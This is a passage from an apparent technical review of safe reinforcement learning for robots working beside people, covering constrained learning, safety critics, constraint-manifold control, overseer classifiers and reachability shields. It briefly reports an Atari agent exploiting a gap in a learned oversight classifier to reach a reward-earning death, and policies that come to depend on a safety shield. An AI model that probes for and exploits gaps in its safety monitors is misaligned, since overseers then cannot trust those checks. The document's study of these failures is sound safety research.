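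Transparency means letting people see why the robot acts as it does. The robot could explain a decision in words, or hesitate visibly when it is uncertain. A controller built from readable rules is easier to understand, but Gu and colleagues warn that such rules can make the robot too cautious.

The remaining challenge is adaptability to different surroundings, which Gu and colleagues sort into four types, labelled E0 to E3:

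- In a trusted environment (E0), the robot has the information it needs and nothing changes. An arm picking up an object from a fixed position is an example.
- In an unstable environment (E1), the robot has the information but the environment changes.
- In an uncertain environment (E2), its information is partial and unreliable.
- In an unknown environment (E3), it has no information at all.

The article says that safety can be ensured in trusted environments and is hard to ensure in the other three. A person who moves about and changes their mind takes the robot out of the trusted category, so the easy case is one without collaboration. The scale also combines how much the robot knows with how much its surroundings change. It ranks a storeroom that the robot has never entered as harder than a familiar workshop where a colleague may change habits every week, although the storeroom may stay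 the same for years and a careful robot could probably map it in an afternoon.

### Can a robot explore safely before it knows what harm is?

The main objection to the three stages concerns their order. To explore safely, a robot has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, but in the framework it learns what people consider safe only in the next stage. In constrained-learning terms, someone has to specify the cost c before the robot starts exploring. The article's discussion of adaptability comes close to acknowledging this, since it recommends bringing human insight and value alignment into the exploratory phase.

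The last stage, collaboration, has a similar problem. It keeps producing situations that the robot has not explored, such as a new partner, an unfamiliar tool or a fitter who now works left-handed. Even with the same partner and tools, the robot's learning may change how the person behaves. If exploration ended with the first stage, the robot has no safe way to find out what to do.

The stages also affect one another. Coroiu and colleagues note that earlier training shapes how a robot interacts with people and therefore what feedback they give it. An arm that has learned during exploration to keep well away from everyone will receive few complaints about crowding, so it cannot learn from them how close people would let it come.

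The comparison with infants makes these difficulties easy to miss. An infant can explore without a concept of harm because its parents understand harm and are close enough to step in, and because it is too weak to hurt them much. An industrial arm has neither protection unless somebody provides it.

Coarse physical limits can come first and finer preferences later. Designers can cap the force on a worker's hand without knowing how that worker likes to receive a screwdriver. Collisions and broken arms, which Gu and colleagues give as examples of signals that software can score, are coarse in this sense. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) applies the idea in simulation. It provides a set of collaborative tasks with a shield, a separate check that provably keeps the simulated person safe while the robot learns. With an added reward for imitating an expert's actions, the robot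 could outperform the expert, so the shield did not prevent useful learning.

This reply answers much of the objection, but it changes the proposal. Force limits already contain value judgements, because a committee had to decide how hard a machine may press on a hand. People who will never work with the robot make those judgements before it starts exploring. In effect, the reply splits value alignment into two parts and moves the general part to the start.

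It also works only for harms that somebody has thought of. For example, a robot can stay within every limit on speed and force and still spill hot tea on a patient's lap, so someone has to tell it that hot tea scalds before it explores with full cups.

### An earlier version with a programmed parent

*Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019) had already compared robot training to raising a child, and Gu and colleagues cite it as an example of people keeping exploration safe. Unlike the later framework, it presents an algorithm and tests it in experiments. The learner was a simulated agent that moved around small grids, and a program played the parent.

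The first of the algorithm's four parts is guidance. Before each step, the agent counts how many times it has asked the parent for guidance in similar surroundings. If the count is f, it asks again with probability pᶠ, where the designer sets p. In completely new surroundings, f is zero and pᶠ is 1, so the agent always asks. It offers two possible actions, and the parent picks one, accepts either or rejects both. After ten questions in the same surroundings, the agent almost never asks again if p is 0.5, but still asks about 90% of the time if p is 0.99.

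In familiar surroundings, the agent acts alone and records clips of its behaviour, which the parent later compares in pairs. The third part, direct policy learning, trains the policy to predict which action the parent would prefer, without first estimating a reward function.

Frye and Feige use a small example to show why they avoid the reward function. An agent can reach its goal in five steps by shoving a box irreversibly into a corner, or in seven by a harmless route. The true reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for the damage, so the short route scores 0 and the harmless one scores 1. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, because both clips lose the same amount, so no one can tell from the parent's answers which version is right. But the short route now scores −5 and the harmless route −6, so an agent that maximises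 this reward will do the damage.

Only the last part, maturation, proceeds in stages. The parent first judges clips of one step, then two, then three, so that the agent learns to plan further ahead. The parent does not need to understand a clever move as long as the clip is long enough to show its benefit. In one test, the agent had to water a garden in episodes of ten steps. The parent's own routine produced about two waterings per episode. An agent that learned from clips of up to four steps did much better, coming close to the best possible result, after 1,000 questions at each clip length.

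Frye and Feige tested safety on an island, where the agent "died" whenever it fell into the water. They trained each version from scratch 1,000 times and counted the deaths before it found the best route:

| Version | Average deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Direct policy learning without guidance | 47 | none | 51 |
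| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agents in the second and fourth rows both asked the parent about 50 questions, but the one that asked before acting died about 80 times less often. In this experiment, the timing of the human input mattered far more than its amount.

The programmed parent always knew the right answer, and Frye and Feige assume throughout that people understand the dangers. Nothing in the grid changes while the agent waits for an answer, but a robot carrying one end of a plank cannot always pause, and a tired worker will not answer 49 questions perfectly. The death counts therefore show that the mechanism works under ideal conditions, but not how many accidents it would prevent in a workshop.

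Parenting nevertheless avoids the circularity in the three-stage order, because the parent has a definition of harm from the start and applies it before the agent acts. The agent asks for guidance whenever its surroundings are new, so even one that has matured for months asks again when it enters an unfamiliar room.

### Phases in time or layers that stay on

If coarse limits come first, they must also remain in force, because a worker's hand is just as easy to injure after the robot has learned the worker's preferences. This suggests that the three stages are better understood as layers that all stay active while the robot works. Gu and colleagues mostly describe phases, in which a robot explores, "then" learns values and "finally" collaborates, but their advice to bring value alignment into exploration fits layers better.

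Recent robotics research supports a similar approach. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train policies to respect the safety constraints that repeatedly come into play, but still run an exact safety filter whenever the robots act. They tested the system on two humanoids working with a person, which showed that it can run on real machines but did not measure how much harm it would prevent. Yu, drawing on the literature, similarly describes safe reinforcement learning as a constraint layer that designers can add to any of the other approaches.

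The layers may fail together. Yu argues that when people adapt to a robot, they undermine several methods at once. Old demonstrations no longer match how people move, and a safety filter calibrated on the same old behaviour also becomes unreliable. Yu knows of no experiment that has tested this. If Yu is right, the layer that sets coarse limits should rely as little as possible on predictions about people. A cap on motor force relies on them less than a filter that forecasts where someone's hand will be.

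A manufacturer who treats the three stages as phases might remove the exploration safeguards once the robot moves to the next phase, leaving none in place when a new partner arrives. If the manufacturer treats them as layers that operate together, it has to decide which layer prevails when they conflict. A sensible rule is that learned preferences may tighten the physical limits but never loosen them, so a worker who likes fast handovers can have them only up to the speed that the contact limits allow.

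Phases are still useful for deciding who teaches the robot and when. Frye and Feige imagine a manufacturer who "parents" household robots in many settings before selling them, so that customers have less teaching to do. In their grid environments, agents trained this way first needed to ask fewer questions to operate safely in new environments. Whether a staged curriculum also makes real robots safer is an empirical question that a later section discusses.

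The three-stage framework's influence on other researchers is hard to judge. The journal's page for the article shows 15 citations, but it is unclear from this count whether anyone has adopted or altered the stages. Coroiu and colleagues' 2026 review covers many of the same topics, including safety during training and mutual adaptation, but does not cite the framework. It divides development by where the robot trains, moving from simulation to realistic settings with real users. Gu and colleagues' stages are defined by what the robot has to achieve, so a developer could combine the two schemes by having the robot explore, learn preferences and practise collaboration in each setting.

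## How can a robot learn by trial and error without hurting anyone?

In the first stage Gu and colleagues describe, the robot has to explore without causing harm. Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, the formal name for the constrained learning described earlier, in which expected cost must stay within a limit d. Suppose the cost is 1 each time the robot bumps into a person and 0 otherwise. If later bumps count as much as early ones, d is the maximum average number of contacts allowed per episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to reset.

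### A budget for accidents

Many algorithms turn the limit into a price. Write J_r and J_c for a policy's expected total reward and expected total cost. The learner then works on this expression:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0: J_r − λ(J_c − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the expression, then raises λ if the policy's cost was above the limit d or lowers it if the cost was below. Suppose each contact counts as one unit of cost. A fast handover earns 10 points and causes 0.3 contacts on average, while a slow one earns 8 points and causes 0.05. If d is 0.1, only the slow handover is within the limit, but the fast one gives the expression a higher value until λ passes 8. Until then, the arm keeps using the fast handover and bumping into people.

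Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies a safety limit each time it updates the robot's policy. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and unsafe behavior, then makes the best change that it predicts will stay within the limit. It also caps the size of the change, because the estimates hold only near the current policy. Even there, they can be wrong because they come from a limited number of trials. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) count this method among those that ensure safety only once learning has converged.

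A robot may be unacceptable even if it stays within its contact limit from the first day. If the limit d is an average of 0.1 contacts per episode, an arm that exactly meets it touches people about 100 times in 1,000 training episodes. An arm that starts at 0.5 contacts per episode and improves steadily to 0.1 touches people about 300 times over the same period, yet its final policy satisfies the constraint. Because the limit applies to the average, an arm could also meet it by bumping someone ten times in one handover and not at all in the next 99.

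A much lower limit is hard to check. With d = 0.001, the arm is allowed to touch someone about once in 1,000 episodes. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 3,000 episodes without a contact to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The policy must stay fixed during those episodes, but a robot that is still learning keeps changing its policy.

This approach protects people only on average, but it needs little prior knowledge. Someone has to define the cost and set the limit, and the robot has to detect each contact. The robot does not need a model of its own body or a policy that already works.

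### Growing outwards from a safe start

If engineers already know some safe behaviour, the robot can start with it and gradually try other settings. The classic tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ of an untried setting's result and a standard deviation σ that measures the uncertainty. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, so σ is small near settings the robot has tried and grows further away.

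In an invented example, a robot arm has to learn how fast it can present a bottle without the force on a person's hand exceeding 140 newtons. Engineers know that 0.3 metres per second is safe. The model estimates a force of 80 newtons at 0.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 15, and 100 newtons at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 30. The robot accepts a speed only if the estimate plus two standard deviations is within the limit, so 0.4 passes at 110 newtons and 0.5 fails at 160. The robot tries 0.4 and measures 82 newtons. This result changes the estimate for 0.5 to 102 newtons and reduces its standard deviation to 12, so that speed now passes at 126. The set of speeds accepted as safe keeps growing this way until no new speed passes.

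The protection holds with high probability if the model's assumption about smoothness is right. That assumption fits a force that rises gradually with speed, but not a bottle that slips as soon as the grip falls below a certain strength, because trials with firmer grips don't show that a slip is near.

Gu and colleagues describe an early version by Sui and colleagues, from 2015, and point out that it needs a set of safe starting states. Its tests included film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that these methods have worked in the real world but handle only a few parameters. Such methods could probably have handled the bottle arm's seven settings, but a neural network that controls every movement has far too many parameters. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to sequences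 of actions, but someone had to reset the system at every time step.

Cautious expansion also limits what a robot can discover. Vignola and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy, but only among the policies it can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, a handover from the person's left and one from the right may both be safe, while every handover in between passes in front of the face, so a robot that starts on the left may never learn that the right is better.

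### Overestimating the danger

A robot can also learn to estimate risk using a safety critic, a neural network that estimates, for each state and action, the probability that the robot will eventually fail catastrophically. An ordinary critic can badly underestimate the risk of actions that are missing from its data, so Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained theirs to overestimate. Their training rule raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, which makes unfamiliar actions look more dangerous. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared such a critic with the true safety values on a simple simulated system and found that it did overestimate the risk.

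The robot draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the estimated risk is at most ε. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. The threshold depends on recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the average probability of failure in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and V = 0.04, the threshold ε is 0.0006. If the robot failed more often than permitted, ε becomes negative and no action meets the threshold. The robot then takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, which may still be unsafe, because the method has no separate way to stop the robot.

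Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of failure after each update, which holds with high probability:

probability of failure ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is how much the critic overestimates, δ is the cap on how far one update may change the policy, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. Even an ε_C of 0.001 would add 1.4 to the bound on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be useless unless the critic overestimated enough to offset this.

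In five simulated tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It needs only a yes-or-no signal of failure, not a model of the robot or a safe starting policy. But a critic that starts with no data can learn only from that signal, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues say the robot must fail a few times. Developers can instead give the critic recorded failures before training begins. For a robot that works beside people, those failures would have to come from simulation or crash dummies.

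### Falling back on a cautious policy

Two methods from 2026 combine these ideas and have been tested on real hardware. Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good, obtained from a simulator or old recordings. Before each action, the robot adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the sum is below d, it takes the action; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the cautious policy steps in often at first and less often as the robot learns how its surroundings behave.

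The test used a remote-controlled racing car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout.

Vignola and colleagues instead draw many plausible models of how the car might respond, and accept a policy only if it keeps the safety penalty within the limit in all of them. In three runs on a similar car, this kept the penalty within the limit, whereas relying on the average estimate led to higher penalties. Their proof applies to Gaussian processes, but the car used a group of neural networks, so the three runs are the only evidence for safety on real hardware.

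Both methods need some prior knowledge to start. Vignola and colleagues argue that no one can certify any policy as safe without it, and they used recordings of real driving to prepare their car.

Both guarantees hold with high probability in every episode, which is a clear advance on methods that are safe only at the end of training. But they limit only the expected cost. With d = 0.1, they would permit the same 100 or so contacts in 1,000 episodes. In Vignola and colleagues' experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, so a run could include a light knock and still count as safe. That standard is reasonable for tyres but may not be for people. Both teams name constraints on individual states as future work.

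Someone also has to put the car back at the start after each episode. Doing the same for a large arm would bring a person within its reach. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) addresses cases where the same action can have different results each time, and reports experiments in simulation and on hardware.

### Moving only in directions that keep the rules

If no contact is acceptable, engineers need a condition that holds at every moment, written k(s) ≤ 0 for every state s the robot passes through. For example, if the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person and is x metres away, then k = 0.3 − x. Liu and colleagues developed ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), a method that keeps such conditions satisfied by changing what the robot's actions mean. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives the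 full theory.

The method adds a variable μ, the slack, which measures the remaining margin, so that k(s) + μ = 0. All the combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. At any point on the surface, the directions of movement that run along it make up the tangent space. The learner may choose any action, however random, but the controller translates the choice into a movement in the tangent space.

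This is safe because the method lets the slack change only slowly when it is small. In one version, the rate is proportional to α = exp(βμ) − 1, which is zero when the margin μ is zero. If the robot is moving straight towards a person, a command of 1 metre per second produces a speed of α/√(1 + α²) metres per second. With β = 4, this is almost the full speed at a margin of 1 metre, 0.77 metres per second at 20 centimetres, 0.22 at 5 centimetres and 0.04 at 1 centimetre. Sideways movement does not change the margin, so it is not slowed.

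The same formula slows the robot when it backs away, which hampers learning. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by altering an action only if it would bring the robot closer to a limit. They tested the change in simulation.

This method offers the strongest protection of those discussed so far because it covers every step and does not need a safe starting policy, but engineers must know the constraints and how the robot moves. With a perfect model, the robot never violates the constraints. Liu and colleagues prove that if disturbances push the robot off course by a limited amount, the violations are also limited. This is a weaker guarantee when the robot works near people, because even a limited violation could hurt someone.

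*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) applied the method to a robot that had to hold a cup upright while avoiding a person working in the same space. A neural network estimated the robot's distance from the person's body, and the controller treated that distance as a constraint. Liu and colleagues report that this allowed the robot to avoid colliding with the person.

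The protection depends on the estimated distance, so if the network places a person's arm further away than it is, the controller will let the robot come too close. The experiment also doesn't show that a robot can safely learn beside a person because, according to Liu and colleagues, earlier work with the method ran only pre-trained policies on real robots.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues let a robot arm learn on real hardware by practising air hockey for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. Another robot put the puck back each time, so nobody had to reach onto the table. In simulated air hockey with an accurate model, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and did not follow commands exactly. Violations became more common when the model overestimated the arm's top speed, because the controller commanded movements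 the arm could not carry out.

People are harder to avoid than a table edge because they move. In a simple simulation, Liu and colleagues had a robot cross a space with ten obstacles moving in fixed patterns. When the obstacles moved at up to half the robot's top speed and it knew their velocities exactly, it always reached its target without a collision. It did worse when obstacles could move faster than it did, as a person's hand easily can near a cautious robot arm. With obstacles moving at up to one and a half times its top speed, it succeeded in 87% of attempts, and its success rate fell to 58% when it had to estimate their velocities from noisy positions. Some collisions happened because several limits applied at once and no available action satisfied them all, as might happen to a robot between two people.

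Some teams don't use this mathematics. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot learns on real hardware under simple geometric rules and replays part of a successful demonstration when it stops making progress. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted that projects can often hard-code the avoidance of catastrophes, but predicted that this would become harder as tasks grew more complex. Fixed rules still work well at an uncluttered bench. But when a person and a robot reach into the same space, a fixed boundary that protects the person may also prevent the robot from doing its job.

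### A person who blocks dangerous moves

A person may recognise danger even when nobody can write the constraint down. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, the researchers trained a classifier on the overseer's decisions. The classifier then replaced the overseer permanently, and the agent continued learning at full speed.

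In two of the games, the agent learned to play well without any catastrophes. The forbidden actions in these games were simple, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. The Pong classifier also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for moving to that area.

Road Runner, in which the player flees from a coyote, was more difficult. Dying at the right moment on the first level let the agent replay it and collect more points than it could on the second. The classifier blocked the usual ways of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to a corner and wait for the coyote. Presumably the classifier had not learned that this position was dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which reduced the death rate to 0.0001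 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. If a robot that receives 60 commands a second failed once per 10,000 commands, it would still fail about once every three minutes.

The classifier's failures matter more than their frequency, because an agent that explores at random and keeps doing whatever earns reward is in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes. The classifier's protection is therefore only as good as its training data, and there is no proof that it works in situations the data doesn't cover.

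Labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. An agent that already avoids most catastrophes provides far fewer examples. If ρ were 100,000, as it was once the agent had learned, the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For a more complicated game, the researchers estimate at least a year. Careful robots are thus the most expensive to supervise in this way.

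In these games, the overseer could also avert catastrophes at the last moment. A person watching a robot arm move at full speed may not have time to intervene, and some mistakes, such as lifting a heavy part with a poor grip, become dangerous only later. A later section covers shields and more recent work on people who step in while a robot does its real job.

### What simulated people leave out

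A robot that learns only in simulation cannot hurt anyone. However, the developer needs a model of the robot and of the objects and people around it, and the protection ends when the policy runs on a real robot.

In *SLAC* (2025), a robot first practises in simulation without a particular task and learns a set of useful movements that it later uses to learn real tasks. It is rewarded for exploring and penalised for large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force. The same penalties worked for all the real-robot tasks in the study. They make dangerous movements less likely but cannot rule them out, because a large enough reward for exploring can outweigh a penalty.

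Simulated physics never exactly matches real physics. Liu and colleagues' air hockey policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where a conventional planning program scored in 30%. Developers often vary the simulated conditions during training to prepare for such gaps. This helps with properties such as friction or the weight of a bottle, because developers can guess the plausible range, but Magliano and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee safety.

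A plausible range of human behaviour is much harder to specify. The simplest simulated person follows a set path and ignores the robot, whereas a real person might flinch, wait for it to pass or reach out to steady what it is carrying. If simulated people always ignore the robot, it cannot learn how its own movements affect them. Making them step aside could be worse, because the robot might learn that it can save time by driving at them. Recordings of real people do not fully solve this, since they show how people behaved around a robot following a different policy. Saunders and colleagues observe that it is hard to simulate how people would change their strategy in response to a learning system, and that tasks involving people are the ones where safety matters most.

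One alternative is to have a second learning agent stand in for the person. Gu and colleagues report that agents trained only with copies of themselves do not work very well with human partners, probably because the copies share habits that people lack. Fictitious Co-Play, a method they discuss, trains the agent with varied partners, some of which are earlier, less skilled versions of others. This should better prepare a robot for a clumsy or inexperienced colleague, but the method's developers had tested it only in a virtual game, where a misjudged movement could not injure the partner.

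## Can a separate safety check guarantee safety whatever the robot has learned?

A shield is a separate program that lets the arm carry out a movement commanded by the learned policy only after proving that the movement cannot hurt anyone, given certain assumptions about the robot and the person. The proof does not depend on how the policy chose the movement, so it applies equally to a policy on its first day of training and to one that changed a minute ago. A shield aims to rule out one kind of harm altogether, usually a collision with a moving robot, whereas many of the methods in the previous section limit how often a learning robot does harm.

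### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield using a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 0 for a safe action, but it must never equal 1 for a dangerous one.

Shields differ in how they keep the robot to approved actions. Suppose an arm can move sideways at velocities from −1 to 1 metre per second, and the program has verified only those from −0.4 to 0.4, but the policy chooses 0.7.

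- Action masking restricts the choice itself. One version shrinks the policy's whole range to fit the safe range, so 0.7 becomes 0.28.
- Action replacement discards the choice and substitutes a safe action, either a random one or a prepared response such as stopping.
- Action projection substitutes the closest safe action, which here is 0.4.

The choice of method affects what the robot learns. Projection turns every command between 0.4 and 1 into 0.4, so the robot practices disproportionately at the edge of what is safe. Random replacement spreads the practice evenly but ignores the action the policy chose. Masking avoids both distortions, but it requires computing most of the safe actions in advance, which is difficult for an arm with six joints beside a moving person. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning. Only three concerned robot arms, and none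 of those used masking. In their tests on a simulated pendulum and drone, all three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

### One cycle of the SaRA shield

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a replacement shield for robot arms, which later papers call SaRA. It relies on reachability analysis, which means computing every place that something could get to within a given time. The policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield runs a check every 4 milliseconds:

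1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the movement that the policy has commanded.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, in which the arm brakes to a full stop. The arm stays on its planned path while braking, so the stop cannot swing it somewhere unexpected. The joints may brake five times as hard as they accelerate in normal work.
3. It computes all the space that the person could occupy before the arm comes to rest. The calculation starts from the measured position of the person's joints, allows for measurement error, and assumes that each joint may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second.
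4. It encloses the parts of the arm and of the person's body in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and tests whether any of the arm's capsules could overlap one of the person's at any time before the arm stops.
5. If there is no overlap, the arm makes the 4-millisecond movement and keeps the new stop in reserve. If there is an overlap, it carries out the last stop that the shield verified.

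Capsules are a crude fit for a human body, but a computer can test them for overlap quickly. A complete check took about half a millisecond on a laptop.

The protection continues indefinitely by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and staying still is its first verified stop. Suppose the arm has a verified stop at the start of some later cycle. If the new plan passes, the arm moves for 4 milliseconds and then has the stop at the end of that plan. If the new plan fails, the arm carries out the old stop, which the shield has already checked against everything the person could do until the arm comes to rest. In both cases the arm starts the next cycle with a verified stop, so the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

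The arm never starts a movement without an escape, so the shield never has to find one during an emergency. Even if the policy issued random or hostile commands, it could not make the arm move without an escape, only make it stop often.

### How much room the check needs

The arm in the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. If a hand can approach it at up to 1.6 metres per second, the check fails when the gap is less than 0.89 metres, without any margin for measurement error.

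With the same brakes, a slower arm may come closer. If its speed is v, the gap it needs is

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3v) + 0.1v + 0.15v²

At a distance of 0.6 metres, the arm can approach at no more than about 0.65 metres per second, and at 0.3 metres, no more than 0.23 metres per second. Within 0.16 metres, the arm cannot move towards the hand at all, because the hand could cross the gap during the reaction time alone.

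Frequent checks keep these distances short. If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to verify a full 200 milliseconds of movement before the braking, and the arm in the example would need 1.41 metres instead of 0.89. Reachability analysis also reduces the distance needed because it compares actual positions over time, so an arm moving sideways past a person may be able to keep its speed at a distance where an arm heading straight for them would have to brake.

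### What shielded robots learned to do

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a person who walks to a table and works with a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. It hit the person while moving in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both versions reached the target about 65% of the time. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which counts as safe in this framework. Most of the rest ran out of time because the person was standing in the way.

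In a second experiment, the person blocked the direct route to the target. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. It never learned to go around the person, but the shielded arm did. Because a collision ended the episode, the shield also gave the arm more chances to discover what worked. The unshielded arm still failed when collisions carried heavy penalties.

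*Human-Robot Gym*, the 2023 collection of simulated tasks by Thumm and colleagues, extends such tests to eight kinds of work, including hammering, lifting a board together and handing objects over in both directions. The simulated people follow motion-capture recordings, 8 to 15 for each task. Whenever the person has to wait for the robot, the program plays a short stretch of the recording forwards and backwards until the robot has done its part. The shield runs 25 times for each learning step.

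The researchers trained robots on six of the tasks. With the best method, success in picking up and placing an object approached 100%. The robots had only partial success at joint lifting and at handing an object to the person. No method the researchers tried solved taking an object from the person or stacking objects together, though newer policies may well do better. The difficulty came mainly from dexterity and the person's movements. A shield can make an incompetent robot harmless, but it doesn't help with either of these problems.

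In the lifting task, a robot trained on seven recordings of people did almost as well on two it had not trained on. Recorded people cannot react to the robot, but with a shield this affects the robot's usefulness more than the person's safety, because the safety proof covers any reaction as long as no part of the body exceeds the assumed speed.

Handovers involve contact, so in these tasks the shield slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second beforehand instead of stopping it. At that speed, the last centimetre takes two seconds.

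### Fewer stops, and policies that lean on the shield

Every intervention takes time, and sudden braking is unpleasant for the person and hard on the motors. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) measured how often the shield intervened in a simulated task where an arm reached for targets near a person. At the start of training, it intervened in up to 7.5% of learning steps. Even after training, it intervened in 2.5%, or ten times in an episode of 400 steps.

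Their remedy is to correct the policy's choice earlier. Before the arm starts an action, the program checks the entire action followed by a stop. If that might trigger the failsafe, the program either tries random alternatives until one passes or looks for a point on the way to the original target that the arm can reach safely. Both methods reduced interventions to about 0.25% of steps. Choosing a point on the way slightly reduced the arm's performance, while trying random alternatives did not. In simpler navigation tasks, however, random search often failed to find an alternative, and choosing a point on the way worked much better. The researchers also ran the policies on a real arm beside a person, but present this only in a video, without measurements.

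A shield can also prevent a policy from learning that its commands are dangerous. Suppose the policy commands a lunge towards a person and the shield stops the arm. If the learner records only the command and what happened next, its data will contain a lunge with no bad result. The policy may then keep commanding lunges, which will put anyone nearby at risk if the shield's sensors fail or someone moves the policy to a robot without a shield.

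Krasowski and colleagues compare several ways to record a training step when the shield corrects the learner's action. The learner can subtract a penalty from the reward. It can also record the safe action that the arm carried out, although this suits only algorithms that can learn from actions their current policy did not choose. The penalty improved training in the paper's pendulum and drone experiments.

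The 2023 experiments suggest that the penalty is hard to set. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the policy triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to put avoiding the shield above everything else, and its performance collapsed. A penalty that works for a pendulum need not work elsewhere, so a developer has to tune it for each task. An alternative, constrained learning with a limit on interventions, failed to produce a good policy in the task with a person, even after extensive tuning. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to that task's greater complexity.

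Correcting actions earlier reduces the number of stops, but the policy may still depend on the shield because the corrections happen outside the policy. A developer can measure this dependence by running the policy in simulation with the shield off and counting the collisions.

### Limiting the energy of a contact

If the arm is allowed to touch people, the shield can limit the energy of the impact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the cycle described above but changes the test. A plan now passes if no contact is possible, or if the kinetic energy of the moving part of the arm is below the limit for the part of the body it might hit.

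The limit depends heavily on whether the person can move away. According to the cited studies, safe forces are up to 20 times higher when a body part can recoil than when the robot traps it against something. A shield that cannot distinguish these cases must slow the arm as if any contact could trap the person. This shield rules out trapping when, for example, the space between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or when every part of the arm that could trap it is moving away from the table. It also treats touching body parts as one larger part, because two hands could get caught in a gap that one hand would slip through.

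*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a first factory application of the SARA limits, to the movements of a robot with learned skills. In the worst case, the robot's energy was 0.295 joules, compared with limits of 0.49 for the hand, 1.30 to 1.50 for the arm and 1.60 for the torso. The researchers left out the head and face because they thought contact there less likely. To meet the limit for the head, the robot would have to slow from 70% of its nominal speed to about 43%. Since energy rises with the square of speed, that implies a limit of about 0.11 joules. The robot therefore met the limits for a worker who stands upright, but not for one who bends down to pick up a dropped part.

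In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small arm to pick objects such as screws from a person's open palm, a task in which contact is almost unavoidable. They included contact force in the reward and set the limit at 50 newtons. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded this limit in 52% of attempts. Rewarding gentle contact as well reduced the figure to 13%, and adding terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand reduced it to about 0.2%.

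The final policy succeeded in about 87% of simulated attempts. Constrained Policy Optimization, described in the previous section, succeeded in 33%, and a method that penalizes violations succeeded in 56%. The penalty method matched *ContactRL* on safety, so *ContactRL*'s advantage over it was a higher success rate. The exact violation rate is unclear because the paper reports one violation in 1,000 episodes but also a rate of 0.20%, which would be two.

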